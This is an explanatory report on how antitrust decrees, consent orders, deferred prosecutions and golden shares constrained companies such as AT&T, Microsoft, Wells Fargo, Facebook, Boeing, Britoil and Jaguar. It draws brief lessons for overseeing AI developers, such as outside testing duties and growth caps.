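By the middle of the century AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer also owned by AT&T, and Bell Laboratories did the research for both. People called the group the Bell System. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split that company into three competing ones. The government also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents.

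The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, sided with AT&T and helped it get the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. After Eisenhower became president, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T sent a list on which the only major concession was patent licensing, and the two sides settled on similar terms in January 1956.

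The decree had two main terms. AT&T had to license its existing patents to almost any applicant without charge, and later patents at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except regulated telecommunications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that AT&T would have to sell Westrex, a film-sound company with sales of $16 million in 1955. AT&T kept Western Electric. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

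Investors seem to have thought AT&T had done well. Its shares rose about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, when its managers were discussing a settlement with Brownell, and hardly reacted to the decree itself. But in 1955 AT&T began slowing its applications at the patent office, because any patent issued after the decree would earn royalties, so free licensing must have cost it something.

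The 1956 decree's ban on other businesses grew from a weak constraint on AT&T into a strong one over twenty-five years. In 1956 AT&T's managers attached little importance to staying out of computers. By 1981 they wanted to sell computer equipment and services so badly that escaping the ban was one of their reasons for accepting a break-up, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

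### What the free patents did

The licensing term covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of American patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts how often later patents cited them. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, even those that are free to use, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on work.

The economists compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents owned by others, matched by year of issue, technical field and number of earlier citations. They used only Bell patents issued before the lawsuit began in 1949, so that AT&T could not have chosen them with the case in mind. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. Between 1955 and 1960 they cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison predicted, or about 0.135 times per patent each year instead of 0.115. Across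 all 7,820 patents, that is roughly 940 additional citations. The economists valued the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion, assuming that nobody would have made any of them without the decree.

Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell patents by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Larger companies could already get a licence by offering patents of their own in exchange, which start-ups could not do. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they did not cite Bell patents any more than before. A general boom in electronics would probably have increased their citations too.

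Almost all the growth came in fields other than telephone equipment, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. In telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit, the economists found no clear increase. A rival could now use AT&T's inventions for free to build a telephone, but AT&T's local companies would not connect it to their lines. The economists found no sign that telephones offered less to invent after 1956, since AT&T's own telecommunications patents did not decline. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion and finds that the gains outside telecommunications lasted.

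The decree therefore helped many people whom the government had not set out to help, while AT&T's telephone competitors had to wait another generation for relief. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the 1949 lawsuit was among the most important events in the growth of the American chip industry, because it led Bell Laboratories to license its technology freely.

### The break-up of 1984

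The FCC spent years trying to open AT&T's network to competitors through rules of conduct. In 1968 it ruled that customers could connect telephones made by other companies. AT&T then required a protective device for these telephones, which only AT&T supplied, and rivals complained of delays. The FCC did not remove the need for the device until 1979. Long-distance rivals such as MCI also depended on AT&T, because their calls had to begin and end on AT&T's local lines, and AT&T could charge them more than it charged itself.

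The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the trial opened in January 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. Much of the new Reagan administration wanted to drop the case, and the Defense Department again argued that a break-up would harm national security. William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop it. He thought a company with a regulated monopoly would always be tempted to use its steady profits to undercut rivals in other markets, so he wanted to separate the monopoly from the company's other businesses.

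In September 1981 Greene rejected AT&T's request to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period and that AT&T would have to refute it. AT&T's lawyers then expected to lose. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (Baxter, Brown and colleagues), AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, later called divestiture the "least worst" of his options. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. It kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and gained the right to sell computers.

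Greene spent several months reviewing the settlement under the Tunney Act and changed it before approving it. He let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages directories. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years, although the Justice Department objected.

On 1 January 1984 AT&T's local companies became seven independent regional firms, known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company connections of the same quality and at the same price as those they gave AT&T. They could not offer long-distance calls, provide information services, such as sending other people's data between computers, or make telephone equipment. To have a restriction lifted, a Baby Bell had to show that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to harm competition in the market it wanted to enter.

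The breakup changed the equipment market quickly. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer 2022) compares patenting in fields where Bell had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not. It finds an increase of 19% a year, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. The Bell companies' own patenting fell by about 24%, but their number of important inventions did not. Patents measure invention only roughly, and electronics changed in many other ways in the 1980s. But the paper also finds that industry research spending jumped, so the increase in patents probably reflects more than companies filing more often.

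Many telephone customers were worse off at first. Profits from long-distance calls had held down local bills, and local rates rose when that subsidy ended. Customers also said they were less satisfied with the service.

### Judge Greene and the Baby Bells

The line-of-business limits had no end date. The Justice Department promised to report every three years on whether they were still necessary, as Judge Stephen Williams recalled in a 1993 appeals court opinion, but Greene made the decision. He also interpreted the limits. Tech Monitor reported that he ruled the ban on manufacturing also covered research and design, which put in doubt agreements that some of the companies had signed.

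Late in the Reagan administration, Alfred Sikes, who ran the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, complained that "a judge and two clerks" were regulating the industry and rejecting expert agencies' advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Renew Blasts at AT&T Judge* reports that he and the Baby Bells wanted the FCC to take over from Judge Greene. They argued that Greene was keeping talented companies out of new markets because of theoretical fears. Long-distance companies, equipment makers and groups of telephone users defended him. One of their lobbyists called him the only person "immune from the incredible political pressure" of seven of the country's largest corporations.

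Sikes had a good point about the workload. Companies had to ask permission for each new venture, and the department usually reviewed the request before Greene saw it. By early 1996 they had obtained well over a hundred waivers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States in Opposition to Petition* reports that the department completed 40 reviews in 1995, more than in the previous three years combined, but still had as many waiting as before. No one had planned for a court to steer the industry for so long. Thomas Kauper, who led the antitrust division when it filed the 1974 case, has admitted that it had no complete telecommunications plan. AT&T had signed the decree while it still owned the local companies, so their later managers could fairly say that someone else had made the bargain for them.

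The charge that Greene ran the industry is overstated. The FCC and state regulators still set telephone rates. Higher courts could correct him, and in 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider, he lifted the ban on information services against his own judgment. Congress could end his role at any time. It did so in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 but kept the most important limit, which barred a Baby Bell from selling long-distance service to its own local customers until it met a list of conditions and won FCC approval. Congress would probably not have kept that limit if only Greene had worried about local monopolies.

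In the last weeks before the Act, three of the Baby Bells asked an appeals court to speed up Greene's rulings, because the new law would let them keep any permission he granted before it took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996) ended the decree as of 8 February 1996. Much of the old Bell System then recombined. One Baby Bell, SBC, bought two of the others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T for $16 billion and took its name.

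### Microsoft and its technical committee

In 1998 the Justice Department and 19 states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The case concerned middleware, which is software such as a web browser that runs on an operating system and can run other programs. If enough programs ran in a browser, users would have less need for Windows. Microsoft had used its contracts to stop computer makers from promoting rival browsers. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the company split in two. The next year an appeals court upheld the main finding of illegal conduct but overturned the breakup order, and the government agreed to a settlement that set rules for Microsoft's conduct.

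The November 2002 judgment barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted competing software. It also gave computer makers and users the right to hide Microsoft's own middleware. Microsoft had to disclose the Windows interfaces that its middleware used and license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers. Competitors could use those protocols to build servers that worked with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's did.

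To check compliance, the judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. The members worked at Microsoft, at its expense, and could read its source code and interview its staff. They could report violations to the government, but the judgment barred both their testimony and their findings as evidence in court.

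The committee spent much of its time on the protocols, which Microsoft had to describe well enough for an outside programmer to use. Microsoft's documents were full of errors and gaps. Most of the judgment was due to expire in November 2007. A 2006 filing by the U.S. Department of Justice extended the protocol rules to November 2009 and gave the government the right to ask for three more years, a request Microsoft agreed not to oppose. According to a hearing transcript published by Justia, the two sides jointly asked for an extension to 12 May 2011. Less than a month before that date, the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) was still reporting work on faults in the documents.

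The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011) cites a report that more than 400 Microsoft employees were preparing the documents. That was roughly one in 200 of the company's staff, so it could easily bear the expense. The documents would have been of little use to competitors if the committee had not kept finding mistakes in them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) claims that nearly every market for desktop middleware had become more competitive, and that the judgment had helped make room for cloud computing and mobile devices. Bert Foer of the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, called the remedy a "slap on the wrist". He pointed out that Windows still ran about 90% of personal computers, Wells Drew reported.

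Foer's figure is inconclusive because the rules were meant to protect middleware, not to take customers from Windows directly. The department's assessment is also inconclusive because it was judging its own work. Firefox and Google's Chrome did win many users from Microsoft's browser, but Google had plenty of money to promote Chrome, and smartphones would have weakened Microsoft in any case. Europe's competition authorities were also pursuing Microsoft over similar protocols at the time, and they fined it €899 million in 2008. Nobody has matched companies to compare with Microsoft, as the economists had matched patents for AT&T. The judgment probably made it riskier for Microsoft to threaten computer makers over Chrome as it had over earlier browsers, but any estimate of how much difference that made is a guess.

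### Why some decrees worked better

A judge can enforce a rule only if it is clear when the company has broken it. The 1956 ban on other businesses was simple enough to keep AT&T out of the computer market for a quarter of a century. Microsoft's compliance with its duty to document its protocols was much harder to judge, since any large set of technical documents contains some errors. The parties needed three and a half extra years to agree that the work was good enough.

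Rules of that kind depend on an observer with the right skills. The Justice Department's lawyers could read all of AT&T's files, but few of them could have tested a description of a network protocol, as Microsoft's committee could. Keeping the committee's findings out of court made it harder to punish Microsoft, but may also have made the company's engineers more willing to talk.

The time a judge has spent on the case also matters. Greene had heard months of evidence before he saw the settlement, so he knew which terms the companies would try to get around. The judge who signed the 1956 decree had heard no evidence and approved terms that AT&T had largely proposed itself.

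Structural change needs less of this supervision. After 1984 a Baby Bell had no reason to favour Western Electric, so nobody had to inspect each order for telephone equipment. The FCC's earlier rule on connecting telephones had left AT&T with the motive and the means to obstruct its rivals. But the break-up still needed rules of conduct, because each Baby Bell had a local monopoly, and those rules took up most of Greene's time.

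It is hard to see what structural change would make an AI developer safer. Separating its research from its products, for example, would not ensure that anyone tested a model properly. A duty to test models before release is a rule of conduct, so Microsoft's committee is the closer precedent. An observer would need access to the models as well as the company's paperwork. The decree's wording would also matter, because a judge could easily tell whether a developer had released a model before a named outside tester finished an agreed list of tests, but would struggle to say whether it had taken "reasonable care".

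## Orders backed by a growth cap, a fine or a prosecution: Wells Fargo, Facebook and Boeing

The Microsoft judgment gave the government a skilled observer, but it could threaten the company with little more than a longer judgment or slow contempt proceedings. Three later settlements carried heavier threats. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier order. The Justice Department charged the aircraft maker Boeing with a crime and promised to drop the charge if the company reformed.

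The Wells Fargo and Facebook settlements were consent orders, which an agency issues and the company agrees not to contest. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but postpone the trial while the company keeps its promises.

| | Wells Fargo, 2018 | Facebook, 2019 | Boeing, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the state's right | Growth beyond the bank's size at the end of 2017 | Misleading users about privacy, or a weak privacy programme | A new crime, or a weak programme against fraud |
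| What the state can see | Quarterly reports, regular meetings, outside reviews | Outside assessments, signed certifications, records on demand | Boeing's own yearly reports and quarterly meetings |
| Who decides | The Federal Reserve | The FTC, then a court | The Justice Department, but a judge must agree to drop the charge |
| Penalty | No growth until the bank reforms | Further fines | Trial on the original charge |
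| How long it lasts | No fixed end | 20 years | Three years |

### Wells Fargo and the $1.95 trillion ceiling

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles collected $185 million from the bank, and further scandals followed, including one over car insurance that customers did not need. The Federal Reserve had known for years that the bank's controls were weak. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, faults the Federal Reserve for sending the bank confidential letters for five years while customers remained exposed.

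The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), made public on 2 February 2018, capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap applied to the average of the bank's assets over two successive quarters. A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, and they grow when it takes in more deposits, so the cap restrained almost every part of the business.

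To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for a stronger board and better risk controls, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts the Federal Reserve had approved. It also gave up its right to challenge the order in court, and every director had to sign. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank would replace four directors by the end of the year, although the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the order itself did not require this.

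The bank's leaders had made growth a stated priority in their 2017 presentations to investors, and some of them flew to Washington to argue against the cap. When that failed, they tried to get it lifted quickly. They had asked for the outside review to be due by 30 September 2018, and they submitted their first plans that April. The Federal Reserve replied that the plans were too incomplete to evaluate. It rejected a second version in March 2019, citing remaining gaps, errors and "illogical timeframes".

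In June 2018 Wells Fargo's chief executive, Tim Sloan, told three directors that his team could resubmit the plans on time but should ask for an extension anyway, according to emails that the House Financial Services Committee obtained. One reason he gave was that asking would persuade the Federal Reserve that the bank cared about more than lifting the cap. His letter to the agency said that the bank needed time for "a robust response".

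Sloan resigned in March 2019, two weeks after he told Congress that the bank was complying with its plans and another regulator publicly contradicted him. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee blamed the Obama administration's regulators for acting too late, but agreed with the Democrats that the bank had typically submitted "a plan for a plan" and that its board had failed to hold managers accountable.

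His successor, Charlie Scharf, came from outside the bank and hired thousands of people to work on risk and controls. Staff examined thousands of internal processes, and a panel scored each repair from 1 to 100 and sent the poor ones back. Staff also found problems that nobody had been looking for, such as a mound of unopened deposit bags that a manager discovered in a branch closet while checking a complaint.

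The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. By the end of September the bank's assets had passed $2 trillion for the first time, which suggests that the cap had been holding them down. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a further outside review. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the bank then had no public consent orders left.

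Representative Maxine Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the bank had earned its release. Their June 2025 letter, published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, listed more recent problems, including a $35 million fine over the bank's treatment of investment clients. The outside reviews are confidential, so the public cannot check the Federal Reserve's conclusion that the controls now work.

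### What the cap cost, and why it differs from a fine

Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, puts the lost profit at about $36 billion over seven years, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main competitors. That assumption may be too generous, because the fake accounts scandal had damaged the bank's reputation. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* finds that other large American banks grew by 18.5% to 141.8% over the period, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them Wells Fargo would have resembled. Estimates of the effect on its market value differ even more. Banking Dive cites a figure of $220 billion from May 2020, while Refinitiv (2023) carries an estimate of about $70 billion. Even the lowest plausible figure is far more than the bank paid in 2016 over the fake accounts.

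The cap cost Wells Fargo $36 billion over seven years, or roughly $14 million a day. The cost was small at first, and more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the months after the order. By August 2020 the estimated lost profit was about $4 billion. Most of the loss came later, when interest rates rose and rivals earned them on bigger balance sheets. The Federal Reserve did not have to predict any of this or choose a sum in advance.

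A cap also gives a company more financial reason to reform than a fine does. Suppose better controls would cost $3 billion. If they ended a cap one year sooner, they would save the company about $5 billion, based on the average yearly cost of Wells Fargo's cap. If the company had instead paid a $5 billion fine, better controls couldn't recover that money and would only reduce the risk of another fine. Cutting the risk of a second $5 billion fine from 50% to 20% would be worth $1.5 billion, so the company would be better off leaving its controls alone.

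A growth cap also shifts the burden of proof to the company. To fine a company again, the government has to discover and prove another breach, while Wells Fargo stayed under its cap until it could show that it had improved. The weakness is that a company in a hurry will produce whatever looks like proof. Federal Reserve staff complained in January 2019 that the bank's leaders were planning their repairs around a date for lifting the cap. Ted Craver, one of the bank's directors, wondered after the first rejection whether they had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". The cap worked only because the Federal Reserve was willing to keep refusing bad plans, even though both sides had expected the cap to last about a year.

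### Facebook's two privacy orders

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges by promising not to mislead its users about privacy and to run a reasonable privacy programme. The settlement mattered mainly because it let the FTC seek penalties if Facebook broke the resulting order, whereas the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception.

According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began breaking the order almost at once. When people used an app on Facebook, its developer could also collect data about their friends. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page. In 2014 the company announced it would stop this data collection, but it gave existing apps another year. The FTC alleges that some apps went on receiving the data until at least June 2018. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of people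 through this access to friends' data.

Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, almost twenty times the largest earlier penalty for a privacy violation anywhere. The penalty was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or about a month's sales. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, and its shares rose when newspapers first reported the amount.

The new order, which lasts twenty years, required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board can remove. The committee approves the company's compliance officers, whom the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot dismiss. Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and a false certificate would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product before launching it. An outside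 assessor, whom the FTC can remove, tests the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say.

The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, said it made "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives", the South China Morning Post reported. He was wrong about the structure, since few listed companies have ever accepted that much interference with their boards. He had a better case on the incentives, because Facebook still earned almost all its money from advertising that worked better the more the company knew about people, and nothing in the order made that less profitable.

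In 2023 the FTC decided that the order was too weak. It alleged that the assessor had found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, and that errors in the Messenger Kids app had let children talk to people their parents had not approved (MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*). It proposed to bar the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from minors' data. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching any new product until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). That would have been a harsh kind of growth cap, because an assessor will almost always find some weakness in a company that size.

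Meta replied that the FTC had no power to rewrite a settlement that a federal judge had approved. The judge, Timothy Kelly, held in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction because the FTC agreement was only an exhibit to his judgment. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the agency's proceeding while Meta appealed, Fortune (2024) reported. The FTC ruled in its own favour in January 2025, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. That May the appeals court overturned Kelly's ruling and let Meta's challenge go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025).

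The two sides were still arguing about this in April 2026, three years after the FTC made its proposal. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) quotes the government's argument that Meta settled in 2020 knowing that the law allowed the agency to modify its orders. The stakes had grown by then because the ban could also cover training AI on minors' data, according to Yuan and Swift (2026) in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*. Meta has since told a federal judge that his court alone has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A sentence in the 2019 order specifying who may change it and how could have prevented most of this dispute.

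Meta now faces far larger bills from the states. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children, it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' time on its apps (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). It admitted no wrongdoing. Two months later a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy, in a case that grew out of Cambridge Analytica (The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, 2026). That is five times what the FTC accepted in 2019 over the same scandal. The FTC chose a certain settlement over a trial, and it now appears to have given up more by doing so than it seemed to at the time.

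### Boeing's deferred prosecution

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, about the range of flight conditions in which the software operated, so pilots' manuals and training did not cover it. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States.

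In the January 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted the facts and accepted terms worth $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which prosecutors calculated as the amount Boeing had saved by not training pilots in simulators. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain of being caught. The twenty-month grounding of the MAX had already cost Boeing some $20 billion, so it lost far more through the FAA's action and the market's response than through the prosecution.

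The department let Boeing report on its own compliance instead of appointing an outside monitor. On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight over Oregon. That May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The department was now in a very strong position, because it could take Boeing to trial and use the company's own admissions as evidence.

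The Justice Department never took Boeing to trial. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December, partly because it gave him too little say over the choice of monitor. In May 2025, under the new Trump administration, the department agreed to drop the charge a month before the trial was due. Boeing promised about $1.1 billion, including the earlier penalty, and would hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The department argued that the deal secured money and reforms immediately, without the risk of a trial.

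O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that he did not think the deal served the public interest, but that the law gave him no power to continue a prosecution against the prosecutors' wishes. Families of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

### A company too important to punish

The law capped any fine on Boeing at $487.2 million, twice what the company had gained from the fraud. The greater threat from a trial was a felony conviction, which can bar a firm from federal contracts. But the government buys fighters, tankers and satellites from Boeing, and airlines have only one other large supplier. In March 2025, two months before dropping the charge, the administration chose Boeing to build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. Nobody outside the Justice Department can show that this influenced the prosecutors, but Boeing's lawyers had good reason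 to doubt that the government would bar the company from defence work.

Banks have benefited from the same reluctance to prosecute. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it, paid $1.9 billion and got a deferred prosecution agreement. Congressional staff later found that prosecutors had recommended charges and that senior officials had overruled them, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Prosecutors often cite Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with 28,000 employees in the United States that collapsed after its indictment in 2002. In 2013 the lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked at listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. This suggests that the danger is smaller than prosecutors claim, but it doesn't settle the matter, because prosecutors may have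 spared the companies most likely to collapse.

Companies find a smaller threat easier to believe. In 2003 the Air Force caught Boeing with a competitor's confidential documents, took about $1 billion of rocket launches away from it and suspended three of its units from new contracts for twenty months. Both Boeing and the launch programme survived. After the panel blew out in 2024, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. This resembles the Wells Fargo cap, but it constrained Boeing for only a few months, because Boeing's factories were in such disorder that they did not reach 38 a month until the middle of 2025.

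Regulators could impose these limits because the country could tolerate the consequences. A government that relies on an AI developer's models for defence could credibly threaten to stop the developer from growing, but not to close it.

### Repeat offenders and corporate monitors

A corporate monitor is an outsider, usually a lawyer, whom a company pays to check its compliance and report to the government. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 255 deferred prosecution and similar agreements from 2001 to 2012 and found that about a quarter required a monitor. Few figures exist on whether monitors work. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements were with companies that had settled with it before.

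Those numbers cannot show whether monitored companies reoffend less. Prosecutors tend to appoint monitors at the worst companies, so a high rate of later offences among them would prove little. Monitors' reports also usually stay secret. HSBC had a monitor for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement, and signed another agreement of the same kind, over currency trading, within weeks of the first one ending. That trading took place before the monitor arrived, so even this well-known case is weak evidence about the monitor's work.

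Evidence about what goes wrong is better. Under its 2016 orders, Wells Fargo had to hire an independent consultant. It hired Grant Thornton, but withheld board minutes and the chief executive's emails from the firm on grounds of legal privilege. When an official said Grant Thornton had told the bank's board that the gaps did not matter, a representative of the firm answered that "we do not know what we do not know". The accounting firm PwC, Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working during the years when the FTC says the company was breaking the order. The 2019 ban on relying mainly on managers' statements was a response to that sort of assessment. An outside inspector who works from documents the company selects will mostly confirm what the company believes about itself.

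### The objection that caps punish customers

The Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo keep taking deposits and making loans, but a bank at its cap has to turn some business away. In April 2020 the government began lending $349 billion through banks to help small businesses survive the pandemic. Wells Fargo calculated that it could handle only $10 billion of these loans. The Federal Reserve agreed to relax the cap for them, but when the money ran out days later, the bank had arranged only about $120 million. Its small-business customers, who had done nothing wrong, were furious.

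Their complaint was fair, but it mostly supports writing exceptions into a cap in advance. In ordinary years a company that wanted a loan could go to another bank, so the cap sent a lot of business to competitors and hurt Wells Fargo badly. A cap harms customers more when they have few alternatives. Airlines waiting for a MAX could not easily switch to Airbus, whose order book was full for years. A cap on an AI developer's computing power would fall somewhere between these cases. Its customers could switch to a rival's model within days, but researchers and hospitals might wait longer for a better one.

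## Golden shares in Britain, the European Union, Israel and Brazil

A government that takes a golden share sets limits on a company before any violation, whereas Wells Fargo, Facebook and Boeing accepted limits after breaking rules. It usually does this when it is selling the company and can still write the articles of association as it likes. Investors know about the restrictions when they buy, and can offer less if they dislike them.

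### Writing the share into the articles

BAE Systems, the British defence contractor, has a single golden share with a face value of £1, which its articles of association call the Special Share. A company's articles usually allow only a minister to hold such a share, and they list the rights that come with it. Common rights include vetoes over mergers, takeovers and changes to the company's constitution, according to Keystone Law's *Do golden shares really protect control?* (2026).

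The veto over constitutional changes protects all the others. In a British company, shareholders with 75% of the votes can normally rewrite the articles. Suppose the articles of a newly privatised company forbid anyone to hold more than 15% of its shares. A bidder could persuade the other shareholders to delete that limit and then buy the company, unless the deletion also needed the minister's written consent.

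Some companies' articles of association let the government outvote everyone else once a bidder has more than half of the ordinary shares. Others require the government's consent before the company sells particular assets. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told MPs that time-limited shares gave former state companies a few years to recover, while permanent ones protected national security. At the time, he held six golden shares. Two were in the telecommunications companies Cable and Wireless and British Telecom, two in the aircraft industry, at Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, and the others in Jaguar and British Steel. Margaret Thatcher's governments had sold all six companies since 1981.

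### BP's takeover of Britoil

The British government began selling Britoil, a Glasgow-based North Sea oil producer, in 1982. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, called the special share "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable. In December 1987, two months after a stock market crash, BP bid £2.27 billion for the company. The Treasury said it would use the share "to prevent any bidder from gaining control of the Britoil board", NZPA-Reuter reported.

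The government had the legal power to do this. Hansard (1988) records Lawson, by then chancellor, explaining that once a bidder passed 50% the government could call a meeting and outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution. BP kept buying anyway, and by late February 1988 it owned about 80% of Britoil but could not choose the directors without the government's agreement.

The government then settled, and Lawson announced that it would not use the share as long as BP kept the promises set out in Hansard (1988). BP would try to raise the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%. It would spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million by the two companies in 1988. The takeover would not reduce the number of employees in Aberdeen and Glasgow, and the government would help choose the chairman and most of the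 non-executive directors. If BP broke these promises, ministers could use the share to remove Britoil's whole board.

Labour's John Smith called the deal a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and reminded Lawson that ministers had promised to protect Britoil's independence. Lawson replied that he had promised to keep out unacceptable owners, and that BP was acceptable. Britoil's articles left that judgment to the government, so he was entitled to make it. BP seems to have guessed correctly that a Conservative government would not fight Britain's largest company to protect a smaller one.

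BP kept most of its promises. By July 1990, according to Hansard (1990), it had raised its estimate of the reserves by 24.5%, nearly five times the target, which suggests that the target was easy. BP and Britoil planned 87 wells that year, up from 52 in 1988, and expected to spend £310 million. The minister counted about 500 more jobs in Scotland. But McGregor reported in the *Herald* that the Commons Energy Committee was not convinced that BP had honoured the spirit of the jobs promise. BP had announced 970 redundancies in Aberdeen and Glasgow, and unions said that people moving from London had replaced Scottish staff.

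The committee also recommended keeping the share for the time being, but the government gave it up. Opponents said that BP had brought drilling forward into 1990, the last year its promises covered, and would cut its activity by half in 1991. The minister did not dispute this, but answered that BP should then have the same freedom as any other oil company.

The share probably cost BP money. Labour's Frank Dobson told MPs that BP expected to save £75 million to £100 million in tax that year once the government gave up the share. If he was right, BP had a good reason to keep its promises until the government did so. It is harder to say how much of the extra drilling BP would have done anyway, since oil companies were exploring more across the North Sea as they recovered from the 1986 collapse in oil prices.

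### Ford's purchase of Jaguar

The government sold the car maker Jaguar in 1984. Under Jaguar's special share, nobody could hold more than 15% of the company, and the minister could veto any change to that limit until 31 December 1990 (Hansard, 1986). The share was meant to protect Jaguar from takeover bids while it established itself as an independent company.

By 1989 Jaguar needed money for new models, and Ford and General Motors both wanted to buy in. Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, preferred General Motors because it proposed to buy a large stake and leave Jaguar independent (Prokesch, 1989, *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion*). The 15% limit helped him, since no one could take over the company against his wishes for another year.

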